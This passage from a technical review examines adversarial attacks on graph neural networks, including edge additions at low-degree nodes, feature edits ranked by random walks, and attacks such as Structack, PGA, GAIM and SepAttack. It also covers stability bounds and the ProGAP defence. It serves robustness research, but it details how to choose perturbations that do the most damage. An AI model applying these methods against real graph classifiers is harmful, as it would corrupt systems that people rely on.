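GIN lost 18 percentage points under Prob-PGD, while the GCN lost two. This may be because GIN does not scale its sum over neighbours, so nothing limits how much the sum can change as edges accumulate. However, Zhang and colleagues do not report the degrees of the selected nodes, so the experiment cannot show whether attacks on GIN are less likely to select low-degree neighbours than attacks on the GCN.

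Zhang and colleagues calculate the exact expected squared change in the output of a model that sums neighbours' features once, without self-connections. The result does not depend on degree. Each changed edge contributes the sum of its two ends' average squared features. Two changed edges that share a node contribute an extra amount, which is positive if both are additions and their other ends have similar features. For example, if every feature is +1 or −1, two separate new edges produce a total squared change of 4. If the edges instead join one node to two nodes with the same feature, the total is 6, because the shared node's sum changes by 2, which contributes 4, and the other two nodes contribute 1 each. An attack on such a model would gain by concentrating its edges on shared nodes, whatever their degree.

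Hubs matter more for feature attacks under sum aggregation, as their total influence in the first table of this comparison suggests. *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks* (Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues, 2024) derives upper limits on a model's vulnerability to changes in node features. The limit for GIN includes the highest degree in the graph, so a single hub can raise it. The limits for a GCN instead depend on the sum of the normalised weights along walks from each node. For a two-layer GCN, these walks have one step, so the sum is essentially the total influence calculated above.

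Sparsity alone need not lower the limit, because in a graph where every node has the same degree, the GCN weights at each node add up to 1 whatever that degree is. Abbahaddou and colleagues nevertheless infer that feature attacks are harder on sparse graphs, and *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) repeats the argument.

### Bounds on the effect of changed edges

The calculations so far concern one edge and a chosen set of features. A stability bound limits how much the output can change for any features. *Interpretable Stability Bounds for Spectral Graph Filters* (Kenlay, Thanou and Dong, 2021) derives one for spectral graph filters, which mix features along the edges by applying a fixed function to a matrix that represents the graph. The paper uses the normalised Laplacian, which contains the weights 1/√(*d_u d_v*) with a minus sign and has no added self-connections.

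The derivation has three steps. For many filters, the change in the output, relative to the size of the input, is at most a constant *C* times the norm of *E*, the difference between the matrices before and after the attack. This norm is at most the largest sum of absolute changes in any row of *E*. Each row belongs to one node, so its sum can be bounded using the degrees around that node:

$$\|E\|_2 \le \max_u \left[ \frac{n_u^+}{\sqrt{d'_u m'_u}} + \frac{n_u^- + \frac{\alpha_u}{1-\alpha_u}(d_u - n_u^-)}{\sqrt{d_u m_u}} \right]$$

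Here *n*⁺ and *n*⁻ are the numbers of edges added and deleted at *u*, *m* is the lowest degree among its neighbours, and α is the largest relative change in degree at *u* or any of its neighbours. A prime marks a value after the attack. The first fraction covers the added edges, and the second covers the deleted edges and the remaining ones, whose weights shift when degrees change.

Suppose every node has three edges, and the attacker links two nodes with no common neighbour. The bound is then 0.79, while the actual largest row sum is 0.38. If every node has 50 edges, the bound is 0.040 and the largest row sum is 0.029. The bound is loose for the sparse graph, but both figures fall sharply as degree rises. Kenlay and colleagues conclude that filters are most stable when the changed edges join high-degree nodes and do not cluster around any one node.

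The bound assumes an unweighted, undirected graph and a filter that stays fixed, so it applies to evasion but not to poisoning. It also excludes graphs with isolated nodes, before or after the attack, and requires α to be below 1, so no node's degree may double. Adding one edge to a leaf doubles its degree from 1 to 2, so the bound does not cover the additions to leaves that the edge-weight formula singles out.

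An upper bound also cannot show that changes at low-degree nodes are harmful, only that changes elsewhere are safe. The earlier paper *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks under Edge Rewiring* (Kenlay, Thanou and Dong, 2020) gives a lower bound, which is that the norm of *E* is at least as large as the biggest change in any single entry. Linking a leaf to the target with two neighbours changes an entry of the GCN's matrix by 0.289, so for some set of features the output of the averaging step must change by at least that proportion. Those features need not resemble the ones in a real graph.

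The 2020 paper also bounds the output of a whole GCN, but only for rewiring that preserves degrees. Each rewiring replaces the edges *u*–*v* and *u′*–*v′* with *u*–*u′* and *v*–*v′*. For *L* layers and *f* features per node, with each feature scaled to unit length across the graph, the proof gives

$$\|H^{(L)} - H_p^{(L)}\|_F \le \sqrt{f}\,L \prod_{l=1}^{L}\|W^{(l)}\|_2 \;\max_u \frac{2R_u}{\sqrt{(d_u+1)(\delta_u+1)}}$$

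*H* is the output and *H* with index *p* is the output after rewiring. *R* is the number of rewirings at *u*, and δ is the lowest degree among the neighbours that *u* loses or gains. The bound depends on degrees in the same way as the weight of a single edge does. It also grows with the number of layers and the size of the learned weights, so it can be large even when all the degrees are high.

Kenlay and colleagues tested the intuition behind the 2021 bound on synthetic graphs of 100 nodes, using a fixed smoothing filter with no trained weights and changing a number of edges equal to 10% of the total. PGD changed the output most. A method designed to keep the row sums small changed it least on graphs whose degrees vary widely, but not on graphs where most nodes have similar degrees. In graphs with a few hubs and many low-degree nodes, PGD tended to select low-degree nodes, while the other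 method edited edges at the hubs. A preference for low degree can therefore arise from the normalisation alone. Where every node had degree 3, PGD tended to place its new edges next to each other. However, the researchers discarded every run in which a node's degree doubled, which removed many runs on the graphs with the most varied degrees.

Simpler bounds give less information about which edges matter. *ASEHybrid* (2026) shows that changing *K* edges alters the GCN's averaging matrix by at most a constant times *K* divided by the lowest degree in the graph, counting the node itself. The constant depends on the ratio between the highest and lowest degrees. The bound is therefore loose in a citation network with both leaves and hubs, and it is the same wherever the attacker changes edges.

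When many edges are rewired, the graph's larger structure may matter more than individual degrees. Nguyen, He and Wai (2021), in *On the Stability of Low Pass Graph Filter*, study this case and find that a smoothing filter's stability depends on how much the rewiring disturbs the graph's communities (densely connected groups of nodes). In a homophilic graph, edges between classes often also join different communities, which may be another reason these edges do so much damage.

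The Cora experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that worst-case bounds are a poor guide to classification errors. Wst-PGD, which maximises the worst-case change, did no more damage than random edges to any of the three models. Prob-PGD, which also accounts for the features, lowered the GCN's accuracy by only 2.2 points with 1,000 changes. Xu and colleagues' PGD attack, which maximises a classification loss, raised a GCN's error rate on Cora by almost ten points while changing at most 5% of the edges. The set-ups differ, but the gap suggests that an edge's effect on the label depends more on which class is supported by the features it brings in than on how much it changes the averaging weights.

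## Where global attacks spend their budget

An attacker who wants to lower accuracy over the whole graph chooses the targets as well as the edges. This favours low-degree nodes, because changing their labels takes fewer edges. In the earlier one-layer calculation, 253 edge changes (5% of Cora's edges) could change the labels of 84 nodes with two neighbours, but only five nodes with 50 neighbours.

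A global attack can also do damage at both ends of an edge. In the seven-paper graph, the link to G that lowers A's one-layer score also moves the score of G, a theory paper, from −0.955 to −0.539. A targeted attack on A would gain nothing from the change at G.

Experiments partly support this reasoning. Global attacks on an ordinary GCN tend to edit low-degree nodes, but they can favour high-degree nodes when the model has a defence. The nodes that the model then misclassifies may have any degree.

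### Structack

Hussain and colleagues measured how the damage from added edges depends on the degree of the nodes they join. In each of five graphs, they sorted the nodes into ten equal groups by degree. For every pair of groups, they added random edges between the two, up to 5% of the graph's edge count, and trained a GCN on the result. The GCN lost more accuracy from edges between low-degree nodes than from edges between high-degree ones. Because the edges within each pair of groups were random, no search method or surrogate model could have produced this pattern.

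In a second experiment, Hussain and colleagues varied the distance between the nodes they linked. For each new edge, they picked one node at random, sorted the others into ten groups by their distance from it, and linked the first node to a random node from one group. Links to distant nodes did more damage, probably because nearby nodes often belong to the same community and share a label.

Neither experiment fully separates the effect of degree from that of distance. Low-degree nodes tend to be far from other nodes, so the most distant groups probably contain many of them, and two random low-degree nodes are probably farther apart than two random hubs.

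The attack Structack combines both findings. With a budget of *k* edges, it selects the 2*k* nodes with the lowest centrality and links them in pairs whose positions in the graph are as dissimilar as possible. It uses no features, labels or model. Hussain and colleagues tried 24 versions, combining five centrality measures or random selection with three similarity measures or random pairing.

The seven best versions did significantly more damage than the rest. Six of them selected nodes by degree or PageRank, one by betweenness, and none by closeness, so low degree was a better guide than a peripheral position to which edges would do damage. The choice of nodes mattered more than how they were paired. Selecting nodes by degree or PageRank and pairing them at random did more damage than half of the other versions.

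The table shows the accuracy of a GCN trained after each attack, with a budget of 5% of the edges:

| Attack | Citeseer | Cora | Cora-ML | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 83.4% | 85.1% | 94.7% |
| Random additions | 72.6% | 80.6% | 82.2% | 83.6% |
| Structack, seven best versions | 71.3–71.9% | 78.4–79.0% | 80.1–80.5% | 75.3–78.9% |
| Metattack | 69.2% | 76.8% | 80.0% | 77.0% |
| PGD | 63.8% | 75.2% | 80.2% | 83.3% |

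Hussain and colleagues describe Structack as comparable to attacks that also use features and labels. This is fair for Cora-ML and Polblogs but not for Citeseer, where Structack lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points, compared with 2.7 for Metattack. On Cora, adding edges at random lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, and Structack's choice of nodes lowered it by only about two more.

The Polblogs result is also weaker evidence about low centrality than it seems. The budget there is 835 edges, which would need 1,670 nodes at one edge per node, but the graph has only 1,222. The attack therefore can't just add one edge to each of the least central nodes, as it can on Cora, where doing so takes about a fifth of all nodes.

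Concentrating on low-degree nodes makes an attack easier to detect. Hussain and colleagues tested whether the degrees and clustering coefficients before and after an attack could come from the same distributions. On Cora, Structack passed only with budgets of up to 0.75% or 1% of the edges, depending on the version. Metattack passed with budgets of up to 1%, random additions up to 2.5% and PGD up to 7.5%. An attacker who must pass such a test has a reason to spread the edges over nodes of different degrees. PGD spread its edges this way and still caused the most damage on Cora, though it had access to the model's parameters.

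Results for other kinds of model are less clear. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Node Embedding Robustness*, Mara, Lijffijt and colleagues (2022) tested simple attacks on nine methods that learn node representations from the edges alone, including DeepWalk. On Citeseer, one of the most damaging ways to add edges was to link random nodes to nodes drawn according to degree, which favours hubs. Overall, however, they found no significant differences between the simple attacks. These methods don't use a GCN's degree-based weights, so the advantage of linking low-degree nodes may depend on those weights. But the budget was 20% of the edges, four times Structack's, and none of the attacks linked only low-degree nodes.

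### Edited nodes and misclassified nodes

Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, examined which edges strong attacks select when they can pick any edge. They used adaptive attacks, which are tailored to each defence, against a GCN and seven defended models on Cora-ML and Citeseer, then averaged the degrees of the nodes at the ends of the changed edges.

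In global attacks, this average tended to be lower than the graph's average degree, which was 4.08 for Cora-ML and 3.48 for Citeseer. Random additions or deletions would not have produced such a low average, so it is evidence that the attacks select low-degree nodes disproportionately often.

The average degree was higher in targeted attacks, and Mujkanovic and colleagues suspect that this comes from their choice of targets. A rough calculation supports them. They chose equal numbers of targets with degrees of 1, 2, 3, 5, 8–10 and 15–25, and the budget grew in proportion to degree. If the attacker changes as many edges at each target as the target has neighbours, and the last two groups have typical degrees of 9 and 20, then the target's degree averages 13 over all the changed edges. Even if every added neighbour were a leaf, the average over both ends of the changed edges would be 7, well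 above the average degree of either graph.

#### High-degree nodes in attacks on SVD-GCN

The preference reversed for one defence, SVD-GCN. It replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation that keeps the graph's main patterns and discards finer detail, including many of the edges that an attack on an ordinary GCN would add. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore weighted each candidate edge by how well it fitted the main patterns, so that the attack would choose edges that survive the approximation.

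The resulting attacks connected nodes of very high degree and high closeness. High-degree nodes probably dominate the main patterns that the approximation keeps, so it also keeps changes to their edges. With a budget of 2% of the edges, the attack reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML to below 24%. Damaging edges are therefore not always at low-degree nodes. Which edges are damaging depends on how the model processes the graph, and a defence that makes edges at low-degree nodes harmless can leave others that do more damage.

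#### Errors across all degrees

Mujkanovic and colleagues grouped the test nodes by degree, from 1 to 9 and then 10 or more, and found that the models misclassified similar shares of every group at all budgets. So even if a global attack mostly edits low-degree nodes, the model does not necessarily misclassify those nodes at a higher rate.

This result combines all the models and both evasion and poisoning attacks, so it could hide a difference in evasion attacks on an ordinary GCN. Poisoning can also cause errors far from the changed edges, because the model applies the weights it learned from the altered graph to every node. When this happens, the degrees of the edited nodes are weak predictors of which nodes the model will misclassify.

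For targeted attacks, the same experiments help explain why low-degree targets are easier to misclassify. When the budget was a fixed percentage of the target's degree, success did not depend on degree. With a budget of 100%, for example, attacks could make one change for a target with one edge and five for a target with five, and they succeeded equally often against both groups. This suggests that when every target gets the same number of changes, low-degree targets are easier to misclassify mostly because the changes are larger relative to their degree.

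### Centrality before and after an attack

Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, appear to contradict the evidence for peripheral nodes. They compared the parts of the graph that attacks had changed with the rest, and found that the changed parts had higher centrality. The table divides their average for the changed parts by their average for the unchanged parts:

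| Measure | Metattack | Nettack | Random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Closeness | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.06 |
| Betweenness | 4.9 | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| Eigenvector centrality | 4.5 | 6.0 | 1.8 |
| Edge betweenness | 2.8 | 4.9 | 2.1 |

Eigenvector centrality is high for nodes whose neighbours are themselves central. Edge betweenness counts the shortest paths that run along an edge.

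Wu and colleagues appear to have measured centrality after the attack, in which case the ratios don't show a preference for central nodes. At least betweenness must come from the attacked graph, because an added edge has none until it is in the graph. The degrees also suggest that they measured after the attack. Random changes are not biased toward high-degree nodes, yet the average degree was 4.51 for the changed parts and 3.35 for the rest. In a graph the size of Cora or Citeseer, random additions equal to 10% of the edges would give each node they touch about 1.2 new edges on average, which is close to this difference.

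An attack can make peripheral nodes central by adding a single edge. A and G are among the least central papers in the seven-paper graph, with a closeness of 0.40, and no shortest path between two other papers runs through either of them. Linking A and G raises the closeness of both to 0.67, above the 0.60 of D, previously the most central paper. The link also puts A on the only shortest path from B to G. A researcher who measured centrality after this attack would conclude that it had chosen the two most central papers.

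Even so, Metattack and Nettack raised the ratios more than random changes did. They may have chosen nodes that were already more central, but there are other possible explanations. Both attacks tend to link nodes of different classes, so their edges may shorten paths between distant parts of the graph more than random edges do. They may also place several edges at the same node, which raises its degree each time. Wu and colleagues conclude that these measures can help detect attacks, which is plausible whichever explanation is right. Finding out which nodes the attacks prefer would require measuring every node's centrality in the original graph.

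### Budget spent on nodes that are already wrong

A global attack tries to increase a loss summed over many nodes, and the choice of loss determines which nodes the attack concentrates on. Training usually uses cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Attacking nodes that the model already misclassifies increases this loss the most, even though making their predictions worse can't add errors.

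Mujkanovic and colleagues instead recommend, among other losses, one that applies the function tanh to the classification margin. It comes from the work on PR-BCD. With two classes, the table shows how fast each loss rises as the margin falls:

| Margin | Prediction | Cross-entropy | Tanh of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | Wrong | 0.982 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | Correct, but close | 0.378 | 0.786 |
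| 4 | Correct by far | 0.018 | 0.001 |

If an edge could lower any one of these margins by the same small amount, an attack using cross-entropy would target the node that is already misclassified, while one using the tanh loss would target the node with a margin of 0.5, the only one whose label is close to changing.

This bias could also produce a preference for low-degree nodes. Models classify these nodes less accurately, so an attack that uses cross-entropy may change many edges at low-degree nodes that are already misclassified. This wasted budget would then partly explain why low-degree nodes often appear among the edited nodes.

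The attack GraD aims to correct this bias in the gradients. Xue, Li and colleagues (2026) compared it with Metattack while testing a defence in *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge*. With a budget of 25% of the edges, GraD reduced the accuracy of an undefended GCN to 50.1% on Cora-ML and 53.8% on Citeseer, compared with 60.0% and 57.5% for Metattack. On Pubmed, GraD did less damage, leaving accuracy at 74.9% compared with 70.5% for Metattack. Correcting the bias therefore doesn't guarantee a stronger attack, and the comparison doesn't show whether GraD and Metattack edit nodes of different degree.

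#### An attack on vulnerable nodes only

PGA (partial graph attack) chooses its target nodes before it chooses any edges. In *Simple and Efficient Partial Graph Adversarial Attack*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023) first attacked nodes one at a time and found that most needed only a few added edges before the model's prediction changed. They then tested how well degree, margin, PageRank, clustering coefficient and eigenvector centrality predicted which nodes a GCN still classified correctly after PGD's global attack. In most cases, margin and degree were the best predictors.

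PGA leaves out nodes with a high degree or a large margin. It also leaves out those with a very small margin, because the attacker doesn't know the true labels and the model may already have misclassified them. It uses its whole budget on the remaining nodes, removing edges near them or linking them to nodes from the class the model ranks second most likely.

The table shows the accuracy of a trained GCN after evasion attacks with a budget of 5% of the edges. The two versions of PGD differ only in their loss, and GreedyRBCD is a greedy version of PR-BCD:

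| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Cora-ML |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 71.5% | 82.9% |
| PGD, margin loss without tanh | 75.8% | 66.1% | 74.0% |
| PGD, tanh loss | 72.3% | 65.6% | 71.7% |
| PR-BCD | 70.3% | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| GreedyRBCD | 68.9% | 62.9% | 67.2% |
| PGA | 66.3% | 61.1% | 62.6% |

Changing the loss alone lowered accuracy by a further 3.5 points on Cora, so targeting different nodes can make an attack much more effective. PGA did the most damage on all three graphs. Its rules limit it to low-degree targets, so its edits don't show which nodes an unrestricted attack would select. Its success does suggest that an attacker loses little by ignoring high-degree targets. But PGA also chooses the other end of each edge differently from the other attacks, which could account for some of its advantage.

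Degree mattered in these experiments, which seems to conflict with the even spread of errors that Mujkanovic and colleagues found, but the two studies measured different things. Zhu and colleagues studied an evasion attack on a GCN and counted only nodes that the model had classified correctly before the attack. Mujkanovic and colleagues combined results from several models and included poisoning. Degree may therefore predict errors well when the weights stay fixed, and less well when the attack also changes what the model learns.

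### Edges near training nodes

Metattack's edges probably also gather near training nodes. The attack does most of its damage by causing the model to learn bad weights, and the model learns those weights only from its predictions for the training nodes. In a two-layer GCN, a new edge can bring new features into such a prediction only if at least one end is a training node or a neighbour of one. Any other new edge can affect training only slightly, by changing the node degrees used to weight existing edges.

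Many random edges would also have an end at or next to a training node. If 10% of the nodes are training nodes and every node has four neighbours, a random node has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of being a training node or next to one. An edge between two random nodes has a 65% chance of having at least one such end. More than 65% of Metattack's edges would need such an end to show that it prefers the neighbourhood of training nodes.

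Such a preference could work against the preference for low degree. A node with many neighbours is more likely to have a training node among them, so an edge attached to it is more likely to influence training. This might help explain why, according to Hussain and colleagues, Metattack has only a slight tendency to link low-degree nodes. Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing nodes of the same degree at different distances from the training nodes.

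### A defence for vulnerable nodes

Xue and colleagues used the supposed preference for vulnerable nodes to design ProGAP, a defence that deletes suspicious edges. ProGAP first trains a detector on a large graph to distinguish the edges PGD added from the original ones. To adapt the detector to another graph without retraining it, ProGAP learns two prompts, which are lists of numbers that it adds to the features of certain nodes. One prompt is for vulnerability due to low degree, and the other is for vulnerability due to low feature similarity between neighbours.

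A node counts as low-degree if its degree is below

$$\tau = \mu - H\sigma$$

where μ is the mean degree, σ is the standard deviation of the degrees, and *H* is the average feature similarity of linked nodes. But ProGAP does not simply give the degree prompt to these nodes. It gives it to nodes for which the share of edges leading to other, higher-degree nodes is below a threshold. A hub surrounded by leaves can therefore receive the prompt, while a leaf attached to a hub does not. ProGAP applies the similarity prompt in the same way, to nodes linked mainly to others that differ from their neighbours.

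Xue and colleagues measured the benefit of each prompt by removing it. The table shows accuracy after poisoning attacks with a budget of 25% of the edges:

| Graph and attack | Both prompts | No degree prompt | No similarity prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GraD | 76.9% | 75.1% | 69.9% |
| Cora, Metattack | 77.4% | 74.6% | 75.1% |
| Citeseer, GraD | 70.1% | 69.6% | 67.4% |
| Citeseer, Metattack | 70.9% | 70.9% | 68.5% |
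| Cora-ML, GraD | 79.1% | 76.3% | 73.8% |
| Cora-ML, Metattack | 78.6% | 73.7% | 76.1% |
| Pubmed, GraD | 82.2% | 82.0% | 81.5% |
| Pubmed, Metattack | 83.6% | 83.3% | 82.4% |

The degree prompt improved accuracy by an average of 1.7 points and the similarity prompt by 3.0. The degree prompt helped most against Metattack on Cora-ML, where it added 4.9 points, but it made almost no difference on Citeseer and Pubmed. The detector itself matters far more, since removing the part that uses the graph's structure lowered accuracy by 16.4 points on Cora under GraD.

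Small differences in these results may not be reliable. On Cora under Metattack, accuracy without the degree prompt varied by about three points between runs, as much as the prompt appeared to add. The main results also list an accuracy of 73.97% for one version of ProGAP on Citeseer after Metattack changed 50% of the edges, which is higher than the 73.15% without an attack. The same mean and standard deviation appear for Cora under GraD, so one of the two entries is probably a copying error.

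## Attacks through features and injected nodes

Edge attacks on an ordinary GCN mostly use low-degree nodes. But an attacker who edits features to lower overall accuracy may do better by choosing high-degree nodes, because they have more total influence on the graph.

### Ranking nodes by random walks

Ma and colleagues consider an attacker who does not know the model's weights or predictions and can edit 1% of the nodes, excluding the best-connected ones. The attacker adds the same change to the features of every selected node, so the attacker mainly has to decide which nodes to select.

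Their importance score uses a random walk. At each step, the walker either stays at its node or moves to a neighbour, and all these options are equally likely. The score of node *i* is

$$I_i = \sum_{j} [M^L]_{ji}$$

where the entry of *M* to the power *L* is the probability that a walk from *j* is at *i* after *L* steps. PageRank is similar, but its walker sometimes restarts elsewhere, and it uses the probabilities that the walk settles into.

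For an *L*-layer GCN with mean aggregation, Ma and colleagues show that this score is proportional to the expected increase in the loss when the attacker slightly changes *i*'s features. The proof assumes that every node's label comes from the same distribution, regardless of its neighbours' labels, so it ignores homophily.

In the seven-paper graph, the scores from two-step walks are 1.20 for C and E; 0.92 for A, B, F and G; and 0.90 for D. C and E have the most edges, while D scores lowest despite being the most central paper. In any connected graph, the score becomes proportional to the degree plus one as the walks get longer. High-degree nodes therefore tend to rank higher, and the attack leaves out the best-connected ones only because a rule forbids editing them.

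The experiments also suggest that high-degree nodes are more useful for an attacker to edit. Ma and colleagues barred the attacker from editing either the 10% or the 30% of nodes with the highest degree. Even when the attacker chose at random from the remaining nodes, accuracy was 0.6 to 3.0 points lower when only the top 10% were barred, in all nine combinations of graph and model. Random selection uses no ranking, so the difference probably comes from the additional high-degree nodes the attacker could edit.

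### Why the loss rises more than the error rate

On Citeseer, Ma and colleagues gradually increased the size of the feature change. When they selected nodes by the importance score, the loss rose almost linearly, but accuracy soon stopped falling.

Ma and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the edited nodes' effects. Once one edit has made the model misclassify a node, a second edit can raise the loss there but can't add another error. Suppose editing a paper in the seven-paper graph makes the model misclassify that paper and all its neighbours. Editing C then causes errors at A, B, C and D. Editing A as well adds no errors, while editing E adds three. Ma and colleagues prove that the error rate has approximately diminishing returns under assumptions that include large feature changes and neighbours that are vulnerable to the same edits, so each further edited node tends to add fewer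 errors.

Their correction selects nodes one at a time:

1. For each node, mark up to 30 nodes where a four-step walk from it is most likely to end.
2. Select the permitted node with the most marks.
3. Delete all marks made by the nodes that marked it, since the attack has probably changed their labels already.
4. Exclude the selected node's neighbours, and repeat from step 2.

The table shows accuracy when the attacker could not edit the top 10% of nodes by degree. JKNet here is a seven-layer model that combines the outputs of its layers:

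| How the attacker selects nodes | Cora, GCN | Citeseer, GCN | Pubmed, GCN | Cora, JKNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.6% | 75.1% | 85.7% | 86.2% |
| At random | 81.3% | 71.3% | 82.0% | 68.8% |
| Highest permitted degree | 78.2% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 60.7% |
| Importance score | 79.5% | 69.9% | 79.8% | 71.2% |
| Corrected score | 78.5% | 65.1% | 77.3% | 52.7% |

The correction strengthened the attack in every reported case, with the largest gain on JKNet, where the original score did worse than random selection. Choosing the highest-degree nodes among those permitted was a strong alternative, and on Cora it damaged the GCN slightly more than the corrected score.

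The attacker in these experiments knew slightly more than the set-up suggests, because Ma and colleagues used the model's gradients, averaged over all nodes, to choose which 2% of the features to change and in which direction. They argue that a real attacker could get this coarse information from knowledge of the subject.

Overlap is not the only reason that loss and errors can diverge. A hub can also spread its influence too thinly to change any label. In the next table, the attacker changes one node's feature from +1 to −1 in a one-layer GCN. Each neighbour has three edges and a score of 0.25 before the attack:

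| Degree of the edited node | Fall in each neighbour's score | Total fall | Neighbours that change label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.500 | 1.50 | 3 |
| 14 | 0.258 | 3.61 | 14 |
| 24 | 0.200 | 4.80 | 0 |
| 99 | 0.100 | 9.90 | 0 |

The total effect keeps growing with degree, but the number of errors peaks at degree 14. A larger feature change would move this peak to a higher degree. The best node to edit may therefore have an intermediate degree, and it depends on how far the attacker can change the features.

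### GAIM: choosing nodes and features together

The attack in *GAIM* estimates how many labels each possible edit would change. It uses a linear surrogate, in which changing feature *k* of node *i* by ε raises a nearby node *j*'s score for a wrong class *c*, relative to its current class *y*, by

$$\alpha_{ij}\,(w_{k,c} - w_{k,y})\,\varepsilon$$

Here α is the weight with which *i*'s features reach *j*, and *w* is an entry of the surrogate's weight matrix. Each feature contributes separately, so the attacker can calculate the best change without a search. The attacker sets each feature to its highest or lowest permitted value, depending on the sign of the bracket, and keeps the changes that contribute most. If the wrong class then scores higher than the current one, GAIM counts *j* as a node that *i* can affect.

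The best change for one neighbour may not be the best for another, and an edit that pushes neighbours towards different classes could weaken both effects. GAIM therefore counts the nodes that node *i* could move to each class, and uses the highest count as *i*'s score. The final edit consists of the feature changes that recur most often across the affected neighbours. To limit overlap, each node counts towards at most one candidate's score.

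With the same limits as in the last comparison (1% of nodes, 2% of their features, and none of the top 10% by degree), GAIM lowered a GCN's accuracy much further than the other attacks:

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 74.9% | 85.0% |
| Highest permitted degree | 80.0% | 65.8% | 74.3% |
| Corrected score of Ma and colleagues | 83.1% | 65.8% | 82.1% |
| GAIM | 67.6% | 57.1% | 61.1% |

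GAIM was not always the strongest attack. Against GAT, a model that learns how much weight to give each neighbour, it left accuracy on Cora at 61.2%, while the best competing attack reduced it to 52.7%.

Most of GAIM's advantage seems to come from the features it changes. When it applied one shared change to all selected nodes, as the competing attacks do, the GCN's accuracy on Cora rose from 67.4% to 77.7%. Choosing the nodes with the highest permitted degree left accuracy only about two points higher than that. GAIM's success is therefore weak evidence that it finds much better nodes, and it provides little evidence about hubs, which the attack could not edit.

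### Dividing a budget among all nodes

Mafi and colleagues remove the limit on which nodes the attacker can edit. Their attacker can change every node's features, subject only to a limit on the total change, and wants to shift the model's scores as far as possible. They simplify the model by removing its non-linear function and allow fractional changes to features. The problem becomes

$$\max_{\Delta X}\; \|\hat{A}^L\, \Delta X\, W\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\Delta X\|_F^2 \le \gamma$$

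The matrix Δ*X* contains the feature changes, with one row per node, and *W* is the product of the weight matrices from all *L* layers. The expression inside the first norm is the matrix of resulting changes in every node's scores, and its norm is the most that this matrix can stretch a vector of length one. The constraint limits the sum of the squared feature changes to γ. If each feature is 0 or 1, switching one adds 1 to this sum.

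The solution has three steps:

1. Split the feature changes into patterns across the nodes that GCN averaging only rescales. These are the eigenvectors of *Â*, and the factors are its eigenvalues.
2. Find the pattern that shrinks least. In a connected graph, the values √(*d* + 1) keep their full size, as shown earlier, and all other patterns shrink. The attacker should therefore spend the whole budget on this one.
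3. Find the direction in feature space that *W* stretches most, and change every node's features in that direction.

The optimal change is the product of a graph part and a weight part:

$$\Delta X^* = \sqrt{\gamma}\; v\, w_1^T, \qquad v_i = \frac{\sqrt{d_i+1}}{\sqrt{\sum_j (d_j+1)}}$$

The graph part *v* sets how much each node changes, and the weight part *w*₁ sets which features change. Mafi and colleagues call this the separation principle, because the attacker can calculate *v* without the model and *w*₁ without the graph. A node with 99 edges changes √(100/2) = 7.1 times as much as a leaf. In the seven-paper graph, C changes by 0.42√γ and A by 0.36√γ.

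The result assumes a connected undirected graph and a linear GCN with fixed weights that the attacker knows. It also assumes that the attacker has access to every node, with no limit on the change at any one node. If the attacker controls only some nodes, Mafi and colleagues suggest using the same proportions among them, but do not prove this is optimal.

Their further claim that the linear optimum is an upper limit on what an attacker can do to the real model is not true in general. For example, two hidden units can together compute the absolute value of a feature, so changing the feature from 0 to 1 changes the output by 1. Without the non-linear function, the two units cancel out, and the linear model predicts no change.

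#### Does the square root of degree help?

In the clearest test, Mafi and colleagues compared this attack with one that uses the same *w*₁ but changes every node equally. They ran both on four citation networks against a two-layer GCN with its non-linear function restored. With the largest budget (√γ = 10), basing the size of each change on the node's degree raised the misclassification rate by a moderate 3 to 10 percentage points more than equal changes did.

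They also report a much larger effect when they replace *v* with random values. On Cora-ML, the full attack lowered accuracy from 85.5% to 28.1%, while the version with random values lowered it only to 74.3%. But the random values had different signs, so some nodes' features moved in one direction and some in the other. Much of this would cancel out when the GCN averages neighbours, so the comparison with equal changes is a better measure of what degree contributes.

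Mafi and colleagues report largest eigenvalues above 2 for three small heterophilic graphs. In the proof, the largest eigenvalue is exactly 1 for any undirected graph, so those experiments probably used a different matrix. The attack did well on these graphs on average, but the theorem may not explain why.

### What a total budget does not show about one node

The theorem describes how to shift the scores of the whole graph, so it does not show which node is easiest to misclassify. The optimal attack shifts a node's score in proportion to √(*d* + 1), so the scores of high-degree nodes move most. But these nodes can start with larger margins. In a one-layer GCN where every node's feature is +1 and each neighbour of a target has three edges, a target with two neighbours has a score of 0.91 before the attack, and a target with 50 has a score of 3.52. The attack shifts the second target's score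 4.1 times as far, but that score started 3.9 times as high, so the two targets are about equally easy to misclassify.

The features of all nodes also shift in the same direction, which raises the scores of some classes and lowers those of others. A node that already belongs to a class whose score rises may only become harder to misclassify.

Mafi and colleagues also derive the optimal attack on a single target *t*, which changes the features of each node *i* in proportion to the weight with which they reach *t* in *L* steps. In the earlier two-layer example, the features of a neighbour of degree 2 counted 13 times as much as those of a hub of degree 100, so this attack would change them 13 times as much. The attack on the whole graph would instead change the hub's features 5.8 times as much as the neighbour's.

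#### The comparison with Nettack

Mafi and colleagues used the targeted version to compare their attack, SepAttack, with Nettack. Each dataset had 40 correctly classified targets, and the researchers repeated the experiment with five random seeds. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded after five feature changes:

| Graph and type of attack | SepAttack | Nettack |
|---|---|---|
| Cora, direct | 23.0% | 19.5% |
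| Cora, influencer | 19.0% | 16.5% |
| Citeseer, direct | 19.5% | 10.5% |
| Citeseer, influencer | 15.5% | 10.0% |

SepAttack also did better with one to four changes. On Cora, it took 5 milliseconds per target, compared with 352 for Nettack in a direct attack.

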